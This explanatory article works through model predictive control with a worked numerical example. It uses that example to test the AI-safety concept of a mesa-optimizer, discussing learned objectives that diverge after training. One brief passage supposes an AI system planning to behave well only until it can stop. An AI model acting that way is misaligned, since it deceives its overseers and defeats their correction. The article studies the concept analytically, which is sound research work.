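# Receding-horizon model predictive control as an example of explicit internal search

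## How a predictive controller chooses each action

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of automatic control in which a computer picks each action by planning ahead. At every time step, the controller uses a mathematical model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, and finds the sequence that minimizes an objective function. It carries out only the first action, then plans again from the state the system has reached. Engineers also call it receding-horizon control because the period the plan covers moves forward with every step.

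The method also serves as a point of comparison in AI research. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training adjusts them automatically until the network's outputs do well by some criterion. Because nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, it can be hard to tell whether a network runs a search of its own, scoring possible outputs by a criterion it represents internally. AI safety researchers call a trained system that does this a mesa-optimizer. In a predictive controller, engineers wrote the search themselves, and anyone can inspect its parts.

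Propoi described a moving-horizon controller in 1963, and in 1967 Lee and Markus proposed measuring a process, rapidly computing a whole schedule of control, using only the first portion and then measuring again. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, credit industry with applying such ideas to operating plants. Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, outlined his version in a doctoral proposal in 1969, but a shortage of computing power kept the concept largely theoretical for years, according to Control Global's *Across an ocean and to the frontier of control theory*. In 1973 a strike kept him inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months, which gave him the chance to try the method. He managed the refinery's catalytic cracking department, so he didn't need anyone's permission to test it there. Skogestad and Adams (2025), in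 *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, trace MPC as a whole to Cutler's work, which seems fair for industrial practice but less so for the idea itself. By 1999 vendors had reported more than 4,600 applications to Qin and Badgwell, and refining made up 67% of those they could classify. The method has since spread to power systems, robotics and aerospace, according to *Teaching model predictive control*, and some robots now solve a new planning problem tens or hundreds of times a second, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

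### The parts of the controller

Control engineers call the system under control the plant, such as a chemical reactor, a car or a robot arm. The state, written x, is a set of numbers describing the plant's present condition, such as the temperatures in a distillation column or the position and speed of a vehicle. At each time step the controller applies a move, written u, which might be a valve position, a voltage or a torque. The model is the controller's rule for predicting the next state from the present state and a move. In industry, engineers mostly fit the model to data from tests on the plant.

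A plan is a sequence of future moves together with the states that the model predicts for it. The horizon, N, is the number of time steps the plan covers. The cost is an explicit function that scores a plan, and lower is better. It usually includes a stage cost, which scores the state and move at each step. It may also include a terminal cost, which scores the plan's last state to approximate the cost of everything after the horizon.

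A common stage cost is a weighted sum of the squared distance of the state from a target and the squared size of the move. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) explain in *Model Predictive Control* that increasing the weight on the state relative to the weight on the moves brings the plant to its target faster but requires larger moves. They add that good weights are not always obvious, and that choosing them is one of the difficulties practitioners face. The target often comes from outside the controller. In a typical refinery, a higher-level program calculates the most profitable steady operating point for each unit, and the predictive controller must bring the unit to that point.

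Constraints are limits that a plan must respect. Rawlings and colleagues regard them as the main feature separating MPC from the older linear quadratic control, which uses the same kind of cost function without limits. They also distinguish limits on moves from limits on states. A valve cannot open further than fully open, whatever the controller commands. A limit on a temperature or pressure is usually a target the operator would like to meet, and a large disturbance can make that impossible. Designers therefore tend to make limits on moves absolute and to let a plan break limits on states, with a penalty added to the cost function when it does.

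Qin and Badgwell note that the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several constraints meet. A controller that predicts a violation several steps ahead can hold the unit close to those constraints without violating them.

### The planning problem and the loop

Grüne and Zanon (2024), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, give a compact statement of the problem that the controller solves at each time step. In slightly simplified notation, it is to choose the moves u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) that minimise

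ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N))

subject to three conditions:

- x(0) is the state the plant is in now;
- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) at every step of the plan;
- h(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 at every step of the plan.

Here ℓ is the stage cost, V the terminal cost and f the model, while h expresses the constraints. The second condition means that the model and the moves determine every later state in the plan. The controller therefore chooses only the moves, and each candidate sequence of moves has exactly one score.

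The controller wraps this problem in a loop:

1. Measure the plant's state, or estimate it from whatever the sensors provide.
2. Search for the lowest-cost plan that starts from that state.
3. Apply the first move of the plan.
4. Wait for the next time step and begin again.

Grüne and Zanon use separate indices for steps in a plan and steps in real time. The index k counts the predicted steps within a plan, while j counts the steps of the real plant. At each step j, the controller computes a new plan, and k starts again from zero.

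The loop does not specify how to carry out step 2, so *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) classes MPC as a control architecture and leaves open the choice of solver, the numerical procedure that finds a low-cost plan. If the model is linear, the cost is quadratic and the constraints are simple bounds, the problem is a quadratic program, a well-understood type that standard software can solve. Nonlinear models require repeated approximation.

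Some commercial controllers compute an approximate answer to save time. One product in Qin and Badgwell's survey solves the problem without limits and then clips any move that exceeds one, which makes it fast enough for missile tracking. Large problems can also be solved quickly. In a 2010 email that Skogestad and Adams reprint, Cutler described an ammonia plant controller that adjusted 41 variables to manage 160 others. It ran every ten seconds and finished its calculation in under half a second.

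### A plant with one number

A plant whose state is a single number shows the whole search on paper. Its rule is

next state = 2x + u

and the model is exactly the same rule, so predictions are perfect. Left alone, the state doubles at every step. The target is zero, the stage cost is x² + u², the horizon is 3, and there is no terminal cost and no constraint. The plant starts at x = 8. A plan consists of three moves, and its cost is the sum of x² + u² over three steps. Doing nothing takes the state through 8, 16 and 32, at a cost of 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,344.

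Both terms of the stage cost matter. Grüne and Zanon use the same plant with a stage cost of u² alone, which penalizes control action but not large states. The lowest-cost plan is then never to act, whatever the horizon, so the state keeps doubling even though the controller solves every optimization problem perfectly. Including x² penalizes large states, so shrinking the state can lower the total cost.

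Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the best plan far more efficiently than trying many combinations of three moves. It starts at the end of the plan and works backwards, computing at each stage the lowest cost still to come from any state. For this plant, that cost always has the form P·x², where P depends only on how many steps remain. P(j) denotes the value of P with j steps to go.

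With no steps left, the remaining cost is zero, so P(0) = 0. With one step left, the cost is x² + u². No later state counts toward the cost, so the best action is u = 0, which leaves a cost of x² and makes P(1) = 1.

With two steps to go, a move u costs x² + u² now and leads to the state 2x + u, from which the last step will cost (2x + u)². The total, x² + u² + (2x + u)², is smallest when u = −x, which keeps the state at x and makes the total 3x². So P(2) = 3.

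The same reasoning covers any number of steps. With j + 1 steps to go, the controller has to minimise

x² + u² + P(j)·(2x + u)²

over u. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the best move, u = −2P(j)x / (1 + P(j)). Putting that move back into the expression gives

P(j+1) = 1 + 4P(j) / (1 + P(j)).

The recursion starts from P(0) = 0 and produces the values 0, 1, 3, 4. Rawlings and colleagues derive the general version, the backward Riccati iteration, for linear plants with any number of state variables, where P is a matrix. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011) applies it to a plant with two state variables, also with a horizon of 3 and no terminal cost. The last move of every plan in that example is zero, as it is here.

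### Scoring the first move

The recursion lets the controller judge a first move without listing everything that might follow it. From x = 8, a first move u costs 64 + u² at once and takes the plant to 16 + u. Two steps then remain, and the best that any continuation can achieve from there is 3(16 + u)². The score of a first move, assuming the best possible continuation, is therefore

64 + u² + 3(16 + u)².

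| First move u | Cost of this step, 64 + u² | Next state, 16 + u | Best cost of the remaining steps | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 16 | 768 | 832 |
| −5 | 89 | 11 | 363 | 452 |
| −10 | 164 | 6 | 108 | 272 |
| −12 | 208 | 4 | 48 | **256** |
| −16 | 320 | 0 | 0 | 320 |

Weak moves add little to the objective at the current step but a lot at later steps. A move of −16 brings the state to zero in one step, so later steps add nothing, but the move itself adds 256. The optimum lies between these extremes. The expression rearranges to 256 + 4(u + 12)², so its minimum over all first moves, including those missing from the table, is 256 at u = −12. The recursion gives the same minimum, since P(3)·x² = 4 × 64 = 256.

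If a constraint limited every move to at most 10 in size, the controller could not choose −12. The best permitted first move would be −10, with a score of 272. This is the lowest score possible within the limit, and it is 16 higher than the score without the constraint.

In control theory and machine learning, P(j)·x² is a value function, which gives the best total obtainable from each state onward. A policy is a rule that assigns a move to each state. With three steps to go, the best move is always −1.5 times the present state, so this controller's policy is u = −1.5x.

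Every predictive controller implements a policy in this sense, as Rawlings and colleagues point out, and an engineer could in principle compute it in advance for all states. That computation is usually intractable for a plant with many state variables and with constraints or a nonlinear model. Solving the planning problem for only the plant's current state is much easier, and in their view this is what makes MPC so useful.

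In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Policies and value functions are often neural networks trained on experience, and "value" usually means expected future reward rather than lowest future cost.

### Planning again

The first plan consists of the moves −12, −4 and 0. It takes the state from 8 to 4 and holds it there for the last step that the cost covers. The controller applies the −12, which brings the plant to 4. The controller then discards the other two moves and solves a new three-step problem from x = 4, whose best first move is −6.

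| Time step | State in the first plan | Move in the first plan | State with replanning | Move with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −12 | 8 | −12 |
| 1 | 4 | −4 | 4 | −6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | – | – | 1 | −1.5 |

The first plan's states are 8, 4, 4, while the plant's actual states are 8, 4, 2, 1. The model is perfect and no disturbance has occurred. The states differ because each new search includes one future step that the previous plan did not. The controller therefore carries out only the first move of its first plan, and the plant's state halves at every step, which does not happen in any individual plan.

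Repeating the search after every move also makes this a closed-loop, or feedback, controller, because each move depends on the latest measurement. A single search would give open-loop control, in which a schedule of moves runs to its end regardless of what happens to the plant. That search uses one measurement and relies on the model for everything else.

Suppose a small disturbance pushes the plant during the first step, so that its state is 5 instead of 4. A controller following the old plan would apply −4 and then 0, taking the state to 6 and then to 12. The replanning controller measures 5, applies −7.5 and brings the state to 2.5. It can correct for the disturbance without identifying the cause, because the measured state already includes the effect.

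*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that repeated optimisation does not guarantee robustness by itself. How well the controller corrects a deviation depends on its sensors, the quality of its predictions, the time it has to compute, and whether the available moves are strong enough to bring the plant back.

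## Whether the controller meets the definition of a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The search space might consist of possible outputs, plans or strategies. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that another optimizer, such as a training algorithm, found while searching for a system to perform a task.

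A predictive controller is an optimizer by this definition, on any ordinary reading of "search". It is not a mesa-optimizer, because engineers wrote it.

### What the definition covers

Whether a system meets the definition depends on what happens inside it, regardless of what it achieves. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools. Similarly, training optimizes image-classification networks to make few errors, but the networks generally perform no optimization themselves.

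Planning algorithms qualify, since they search through possible plans and pick ones that do well by some objective. Hubinger and colleagues' first neural network example is TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent. TreeQN searches a tree of possible futures within its own compressed representation of the environment to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Its designers built in the tree search, so Hubinger and colleagues call it "an optimizer by design". Their other example, Universal Planning Networks, was designed to find plans by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts numbers in the direction that improves a score. They thought that training might produce such a planner even if nobody designed it in, because other experiments had shown that recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, can learn optimization algorithms.

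*Risks from Learned Optimization* never mentions MPC, but MPC is a planning algorithm, so the paper's general statement about planning algorithms covers it. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) explicitly classifies MPC as "direct optimization", which means working out a response to each new situation on the spot.

Evan Hubinger gave two reasons on the podcast AXRP in 2021 for defining an optimizer by its internal workings. A network that runs a search and one that applies rules of thumb can give the same results throughout training, so watching their behavior during training can't distinguish them, but they may behave differently in new situations. Hubinger also wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer, which is hard to answer without knowing what one looks like inside.

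Definitions based on behavior also have a problem, since they can be too broad. In a forum answer under *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a thing is more optimizer-like the more reliably it reaches a target across different starting conditions and despite obstacles. *A new definition of optimizer* objects that one definition of this type would count an unattended toaster as an optimizer, because the bread ends up toasted or burnt however anyone rearranges it.

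### The controller, clause by clause

The controller in the running example plans three moves ahead, so its search space is the set of all three-move sequences. Each sequence has exactly one score.

The objective is the sum of x² + u² over the three steps. It is written explicitly in the program, so an engineer can find, read and change it without touching the model or the solver. Hubinger and colleagues describe a search for high scores, while a controller searches for a low cost, but reversing the sign turns one into the other. Constraints rule plans out without appearing in the cost, so a constrained controller looks for the lowest cost among the permitted plans.

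All of this also has to happen inside the system. The model, cost function and solver run on the controller's own computer, so the condition is met as long as "the system" means the controller. It would not be met for a valve that only receives the command. Some numbers come from outside, such as the target of a refinery controller, and a new target changes which plan scores best, but the scoring function itself stays inside the controller.

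In *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, points out that people use the word both for a system that solves an optimization problem and for one that pushes its environment in some direction. A computer running a linear program solver is an optimizer only in the first sense, unless someone connects it to the world in an unusual way. A simple reinforcement learning agent that looks up its actions in a table pushes its environment in some direction without running an optimization algorithm internally, so it fits only the second sense.

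MPC both solves an optimization problem and acts on the plant. Its model ties the solver's variables to the plant's state, so the solution is also a move that affects the plant. In one reply to Skalse, "agent" means only an optimizer that searches over what its own action should be. This definition fits a predictive controller exactly, although the controller in a chemical plant has none of the general abilities that "agent" tends to suggest.

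The argument for using MPC as a yardstick is that each term in the definition corresponds to a separate piece of code. In TreeQN, designers supplied the search but training shaped the representation it runs on, so someone reading the code sees only part of what determines the result. A chess program with a handwritten rule for evaluating positions is about as transparent as MPC. The main difference is that MPC acts on a physical process, which may not behave as the model predicts.

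### The missing base optimizer

"Mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below" and is used as the opposite of "meta". Hubinger and colleagues call the process that selects a system the base optimizer, which in machine learning is usually some form of gradient descent. Mesa-optimization occurs when the base optimizer finds a model that is itself an optimizer, because searching helps with the task. The mesa-objective is the criterion this model uses in its own search. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good results during training, not one that programmers wrote.

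A hand-designed controller has no base optimizer of this kind. One possible reply is that the engineer fills that role, just as the human designer in the bottle cap example counts as an optimizer who searched through possible tools. An engineer who tries different sets of weights until a process unit runs smoothly is also searching through possible controllers. Hubinger and colleagues mostly have a simple algorithm in mind as the base optimizer, not an intelligent designer, but they allow that some of their points would apply to a designer too.

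Still, the reply misses that mesa-optimizers are worrying because nobody chose their objective. A mesa-objective can fit the training criterion on every training example and diverge from it later. The engineer chose the controller's objective, x² + u², and if that is a poor choice, the mistake is in a formula that people wrote and can read. Industrial engineers usually fit the controller's model to data from plant tests, but this matters little because the fitting procedure sets the numbers in the model, while the engineers still write both the search and the cost function.

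Programs that play Go, chess and shogi are an intermediate case. Hubinger and colleagues describe the designers of these programs as "explicitly making an optimizer", because the programs combine a hard-coded tree search with learned heuristics. Hard-coding the search might make training less likely to produce another one, and it might let designers specify or train the objective directly. When Hubinger and colleagues discuss that last possibility, they refer to a "mesa-optimizer" with a human-written search algorithm, so they do not use the term entirely strictly.

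Unlike an MPC controller, the network described in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides from 2026, meets both parts of the definition. The slides present the network, which learned to plan through reinforcement learning, as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". Researchers had to look for the plans and the model inside the network, whereas in MPC they could read both in the source code.

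### What counts as a search

Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so it is hard to judge whether a given model is one. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "search". In the running example, for instance, several quite different computations find the same move.

Checking every possible plan is the most literal kind of search. If moves had to be whole numbers from −20 to 20, there would be 41 × 41 × 41 = 68,921 plans of three moves. A computer could score them all and select −12, −4, 0, which has the lowest cost, 256.

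Practical solvers don't work that way. With the best possible continuation assumed, the score of a first move u from x = 8 is 256 + 4(u + 12)². The slope of this curve at any point is 8(u + 12), so at u = 0 it is 96, which means that lowering u will lower the score. Gradient descent uses the slope to decide where to go next. If the solver subtracts one-sixteenth of the slope each time, it proceeds as follows:

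| Iteration | First move u | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | −6 | 400 |
| 2 | −9 | 292 |
| 3 | −10.5 | 265 |

Each iteration halves the distance to −12. The solver computes one slope at a time and never evaluates most of the available moves. Quadratic programming software uses more sophisticated steps and handles constraints, but it also moves toward the best plan without listing the others.

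A quadratic-programming solver doesn't list candidate plans, but it still counts as search by the standard used in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019). The paper classifies machine learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters and improve them. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm of this kind, doesn't list candidate networks either, so a definition of "search" strict enough to exclude the solver would also exclude the base optimizer.

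Suppose a controller only has time for one solver iteration. It would apply −6, with a score of 400, and the plant would move to 10 instead of 4. The result is poor, but the controller reached it by using the cost function to move to a better-scoring candidate. The definition requires a system to look for high-scoring elements, but not to find the best one.

Counting iterations doesn't help much either. A solver that also uses the curvature of the score, which is 8 everywhere, can go from 0 to −12 in one iteration by dividing the slope of 96 by 8. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues note in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (2022) that controllers commonly start each search from the result of the previous time step. A solver that runs one iteration per time step may therefore be continuing a search that began many steps earlier.

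Dynamic programming is harder to classify. At every time step, the controller could run the recursion from the previous section, get the values 0, 1 and 3, and compute the move as −2 × 3 × 8 / 4 = −12. The cost function determines the numbers in the recursion, and the result is exactly the first move that minimizes the cost. But the controller never generates candidate moves to compare, so whether this counts as a search or as evaluating a formula seems to be a matter of choice.

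### A stored rule that behaves identically

Now suppose that a constraint limits every move to at most 10 in size. The planning controller solves its three-step problem at each time step, subject to that limit. The first move it finds always agrees with this rule:

- if x is below −6⅔, apply 10;
- if x is between −6⅔ and 6⅔, apply −1.5x;
- if x is above 6⅔, apply −10.

In the middle range, the best unconstrained plan is −1.5x followed by −0.5x and 0. None of these exceeds 10, so the limit makes no difference. Outside that range, the controller would do better with a first move larger than 10, and the total score improves as the move grows toward the limit, so the controller applies the largest move it can.

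A device that stores these three lines applies the same input as the planner in every possible state. Starting from 8, both apply −10, then −9, then −4.5, which moves the state to 6, 3 and 1.5. Both bring the state toward zero from any start between −10 and 10. Outside that range, the largest permitted move is too small to bring the state back, and both fail in the same way.

The device contains no model, cost function or plans. Whoever computed its rule did the optimizing, as the designer did for the bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, "will never be a mesa-optimizer", and the stored rule is a compact table. They make a similar point about tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough for perfect play, so training need not produce a player that searches. Control engineers build controllers of this kind for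 small problems and call the method explicit MPC because the whole law is written out in advance. By the 2019 definition, however, this version of MPC does no explicit search.

Hubinger argued on AXRP that systems that behave the same in training may behave differently in new situations. For this plant, the planner and the stored rule agree on every state, so a difference can appear only if the problem itself changes. Suppose an engineer removes the penalty on moves, changing the cost function from x² + u² to x². From x = 4, the planner now applies −8 and brings the state to zero in one step. The stored rule still applies −6, which leaves the state at 2, and it will keep doing so until someone computes a new rule. The same would happen after a change to the model or to the limit on moves.

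### Planning distilled into a network

For a plant with many state variables, it is usually impossible to write out the stored rule, but a neural network can learn to approximate it from examples of a planner's decisions. Researchers call this distillation. The result is an amortised policy, a learned mapping from situation to action that does no planning when it runs. It is called amortised because the computation done in training is spread over all later decisions.

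Byravan and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a small humanoid with 20 degrees of freedom. In their tests of planning alone, the planner sampled 2,000 candidates, looked 30 time steps ahead and carried out the first action of the resulting plan. This is a literal search. They then trained a policy partly to copy the planner's actions and partly by reinforcement learning. The policy could run without the planner, and they report no loss of performance. Policies trained on the planner's data by reinforcement learning alone did not reliably perform well without the planner.

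A distilled network that performs as well as the controller could in principle still be running a search that its behavior doesn't reveal. It also doesn't match the controller exactly, as the stored rule does. How closely it matches depends on which situations its training data covered, and Byravan and colleagues note that policies from model-free reinforcement learning often generalize poorly beyond the situations they were trained on.

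The same experiments show how much a planner's performance may depend on learning. On a task in which the humanoid had to reach one target pose after another, planning from random candidates scored at most 19, even with a perfect model. A policy that had learned typical movements but received no information about the target scored 36. When the planner drew its candidates from that policy, it scored up to 178, while a successful trained agent scored about 730. The combined system clearly searches, but much of its success comes from learning which actions to consider.

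Millidge draws this contrast more generally, between direct and amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer computes its answer when a new situation arises, and with unlimited computing time it would find the best one. An amortized optimizer has learned from a set of solved cases, so its answer in a new situation depends on how well that learning generalizes. A predictive controller also evaluates its cost function at every time step, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning without a planner uses rewards to adjust its policy during training and need not use them when it acts. Many systems are hybrids. Millidge's example is the Go program AlphaGo, whose tree search relies heavily on learned predictions.

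A reader of Millidge's post offers an example from language models. Developers can use an amortised method, training a model on a score that reflects human preferences so that it produces a good answer in one attempt. Or they can use a direct method, leaving the model as it is, having it write many answers to each question and keeping the one that scores highest. The direct method is literally a search, although the developers wrote the search loop.

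In these terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that has formed inside an amortised one. A commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of the post, thought that "direct optimizer" sounded almost exactly like "mesa-optimizer". Both search when they make a decision, but a mesa-optimizer's search must have come from training. No training process produced MPC, so it is a direct optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer.

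### Narrow and broad senses of search

In the narrow sense, a system searches only if it generates candidates, evaluates them and moves to better ones. Some researchers prefer a broader sense, in which a system searches if it behaves as though it were doing this, especially in situations unlike its training.

Whether AlphaZero's neural network counts as searching on its own depends on which of the two senses is used. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that also learned chess and shogi, combines the network with a tree search during play, and in training the network learns to imitate the results of that search. If the tree search were removed and the network chose moves alone, it probably wouldn't be searching in the narrow sense, but it may be the clearest case of a network that searches in the broad sense. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cites a rating of 3,055, which is very strong, for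 AlphaGo Zero, a closely related Go program, without its tree search. As the post acknowledges, the rating doesn't show which kind of computation produced that play.

The same post compares such networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. With no time to work through a tree of variations, the grandmaster relies on intuitions shaped by years of slower analysis, so the move approximates the result of a search without coming from one. The post predicts that networks will contain messy combinations of heuristics and fragments of search, with no sharp line at which optimization begins. It also warns that the formal definition may be too broad. For example, the attention mechanism in a language model scans many inputs and gives more weight to some of them, which could be described as a search, though not very helpfully.

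People also disagree about how much iteration a real search requires. Millidge expected direct optimizers to need a lot, which would make powerful ones hard to fit into a network that performs a fixed number of steps per output. One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the space of such networks is large enough to contain surprises. Millidge also acknowledged that a search might extend over many outputs when a model can read what it has already written.

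Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argues that humans fail the narrow definition because most of their optimizing is implicit. Yet Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example of mesa-optimizers, with evolution as the base optimizer. A person planning a journey may well compare routes, but it is much less obvious that the brain contains an explicit function that scores them.

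The stored rule is a problem for the broad sense because it behaves as though it were searching in every state the plant can reach. If the test covers only changes of state, the stored rule counts as searching, and so does any thermostat whose settings agree with some planner. If the test also includes changes to the cost, the model or the limits, the planner passes and the stored rule fails. This stricter version seems more useful because it identifies something planners can do that tables can't. It is easy to apply to MPC, where an engineer can edit the cost directly. With a trained network, researchers would first have to find out whether it contains anything that works as a cost.

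### Controllers that do not search

Soon after the 2019 paper appeared, Abram Demski raised a different objection in *Selection vs Control* (2019). Demski asked why a definition of optimization should require search, rather than how to interpret the word.

Demski distinguishes selection from control. In selection, a process can try any option, find out how good it is and try another, and only the final choice matters. Training a neural network works this way. In control, a process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes affects which turns it can make later. Hubinger and colleagues restricted their definition to selection, and Demski doubts that this was obviously right.

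Besides bottle caps, the restriction excludes thermostats, which sense a temperature and correct it, and living plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings though no single part of them appears to represent a target. Demski's most telling example is the guided missile, which may use a simple model to track its target and still compute its course from explicit formulas. Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work, but one built this way would have a model and an objective and would still fail the definition because it doesn't search. The controller that computes −12 from the recursion has the same design.

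Playing chess is a control problem because every move in a real game counts, but a chess program chooses each move by examining many possible ones. Demski describes this as using a selection process to implement a control process, and considers it the best known way to build very powerful controllers. Predictive control has the same structure. The plant in the running example goes through 8, 4, 2 and 1 once, and the controller can't take a move back. Within the model, the controller can try −5, −10 and −16 from the same starting point and discard them all without affecting the plant.

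This gives two ways to judge one controller. It does well as a selector if it finds the plan with the lowest cost according to its model, and as a controller if the real plant ends up where it should. Demski compares this difference to the one between a map and the territory, and thinks that people who confuse selection with control are confusing the map with the territory.

Demski also considers whether the boundary could depend on how difficult it is to evaluate an option. If evaluation is very easy, a process can check every option, as in the list of 68,921 plans. If it is prohibitively difficult, the process has to commit to one option and make it a good one, which is pure control. A solver with time for only one iteration is close to pure control. Demski likes the idea but finds exceptions, such as a thermostat with perfect information, which still isn't searching for anything. At the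 end of the post, Demski is still somewhat confused about where the boundary is, and is open to the view that selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system.

The narrower definition can cause AI safety researchers to overlook some dangerous systems. Demski thinks that a system without internal search could still optimize powerfully for the wrong thing, and that the results could be severe. Without search, though, it could not work out a plan to behave well only until it had an opportunity to stop. This seems a fair way to divide the problem. The 2019 definition covers the systems that could scheme in this way, but failing to find search inside a network would not show that the network is harmless.

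Hubinger and colleagues partly concede the point. They ultimately worry about a system that steadily pursues a coherent but unsafe goal, and they assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent goals. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such goals.

The one-number plant shows that behavior alone may not reveal whether a controller searches. The stored rule brings the state toward zero as steadily as the planner does, but without searching. In the variant with a stage cost of u² alone, the controller searches by an explicit objective at every time step and always finds the best plan, which is to do nothing. Anyone watching the plant would conclude that the controller was switched off.

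## The model: how prediction errors affect the search

A predictive controller uses a model, an estimate of the plant's present state, and a cost function, and any one of these can be wrong while the other two are right. Suppose the sensor in the running example always reads 2 too low. The plant settles at 6, because the sensor reads 4 there and the controller applies −6, which keeps the state at 6. Improving the model or the cost function wouldn't help, because both are already correct.

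When the model is wrong, the plan with the lowest predicted cost may not be the one with the lowest cost on the plant.

### A wrong number in the model

The plant's rule is still 2x + u. Suppose that the engineers measured it badly, so that the model is ax + u, where a is their estimate of the factor 2. Running the recursion from the first section with a in place of 2 gives P(2) = 1 + a²/2, and the controller's first move becomes

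u = −x · a(a² + 2) / (a² + 4).

When a = 2, this is the −1.5x from earlier. The table shows the results for other values of a when the plant starts at 8. The last column is the sum of x² + u² along the path the plant actually takes.

| Factor in the model | Controller's rule | Predicted next state | Actual next state | Change in the state at each step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −2.01x | 3.90 | −0.10 | × −0.01 | 323 |
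| 2.0 | −1.50x | 4.00 | 4.00 | × 0.50 | 277 |
| 1.8 | −1.30x | 3.98 | 5.58 | × 0.70 | 336 |
| 1.5 | −1.02x | 3.84 | 7.84 | × 0.98 | 3,298 |
| 1.4 | −0.93x | 3.76 | 8.56 | × 1.07 | no limit |

An estimate of 1.8 makes the controller slower and raises its cost by about a fifth. At 1.5 the state barely shrinks, and below about 1.48 it grows. Overestimates do less harm here. At 2.5 the controller makes larger moves than necessary but still brings the state almost to zero in one step. Only a much larger overestimate, such as 3.5, makes it overshoot so far that the state grows.

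In every row, the model predicts a next state close to 4, about half the current state, so nothing in the search itself distinguishes the good rows from the bad ones.

The scores of whole plans show the same problem. With a factor of 1.5, the plan with the lowest score is −8.16, −2.88, 0. The model scores it at 162, but its true score on the plant is 364. The plan −12, −4, 0 has a true score of 256, but the search rejects it because the wrong model scores it at 240. The solver has correctly minimized the model's score, so a better solver would choose the same plan.

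### What replanning corrects

Replanning stops prediction errors from accumulating. With a factor of 1.8, the model predicts that the first plan will take the state from 8 to 3.98 and then 3.58. If the controller carried out the plan without measuring again, the plant would go to 5.58 and then 7.58. When the controller measures and replans at each step, the plant goes to 5.58 and then 3.89.

Each new plan still uses the wrong factor, however, so the controller makes the same proportional mistake at every step. Replanning also can't remove a steady disturbance that the model leaves out. If something adds 1 to the state at every step, a controller with the correct factor brings the plant to 2 and keeps it there. At 2, it applies −3, and the plant moves to 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, while the model predicts 1. Engineers can correct the model by comparing its predictions with measurements. Adding the missing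 1 to later predictions lets the controller bring the state to zero. Changing the cost function can also offset some model errors.

In *Deep Model Predictive Optimization*, Sacks, Rana and colleagues (2023) tested controllers on a real quadrotor following zigzag paths. They attached a cardboard drag plate to the quadrotor and flew it in turbulent wind. Under these conditions, their own planner, which uses a learned update rule in its solver, did about as well as a standard predictive controller and 14% better than a policy network trained without planning. The policy network also received new measurements 50 times a second, so feedback alone doesn't explain the difference. Planning from a physical model seems to have carried over better to conditions not included in training.

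### How the search finds errors

A wrong factor in the model distorts every plan in much the same way. A learned model is more likely to be accurate in most situations and badly wrong in a few, and a search can make those rare errors frequent.

Suppose the controller can choose any whole-number move from −30 to 10. Its model is right about 40 of these 41 moves, but it predicts that a move of −2 would take the state from 8 to 0, when the true next state is 14. The wrong prediction gives −2 a score of 68, which is better than the 256 for −12, so the controller applies −2. A correct prediction would have given −2 a score of 656.

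Now suppose the error has the same size but the opposite direction, so that the model predicts 28 instead of 14. The move's score is then 2,420, so the controller does not choose it and the error does no harm. The average size of the error over all moves is the same in both cases. An error does harm when it makes a bad plan look good, because the search selects the plans that look best.

Replanning doesn't correct for the model's error here, even if the error occurs only at state 8. From 14, the controller could apply −21 and bring the plant to 7, and the best plan starting with that move scores 784. But applying −20 returns the plant to 8, where the model wrongly predicts that −2 will bring the state to 0, so that plan scores 664. The controller chooses the lower score and applies −20, then −2 again, and the plant alternates between 8 and 14. If the model makes the same error in every state,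 the controller keeps applying −2, and the state goes from 8 to 14, 26 and 50.

Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose ten options are equally good, and each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one estimate is too high is 1,023 in 1,024, so the option that looks best is almost always overrated. Reinforcement learning researchers call this overestimation bias. It affects value functions as well as models, and a planner that uses a value function as its terminal cost is exposed to errors in both.

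### Search with an accurate model

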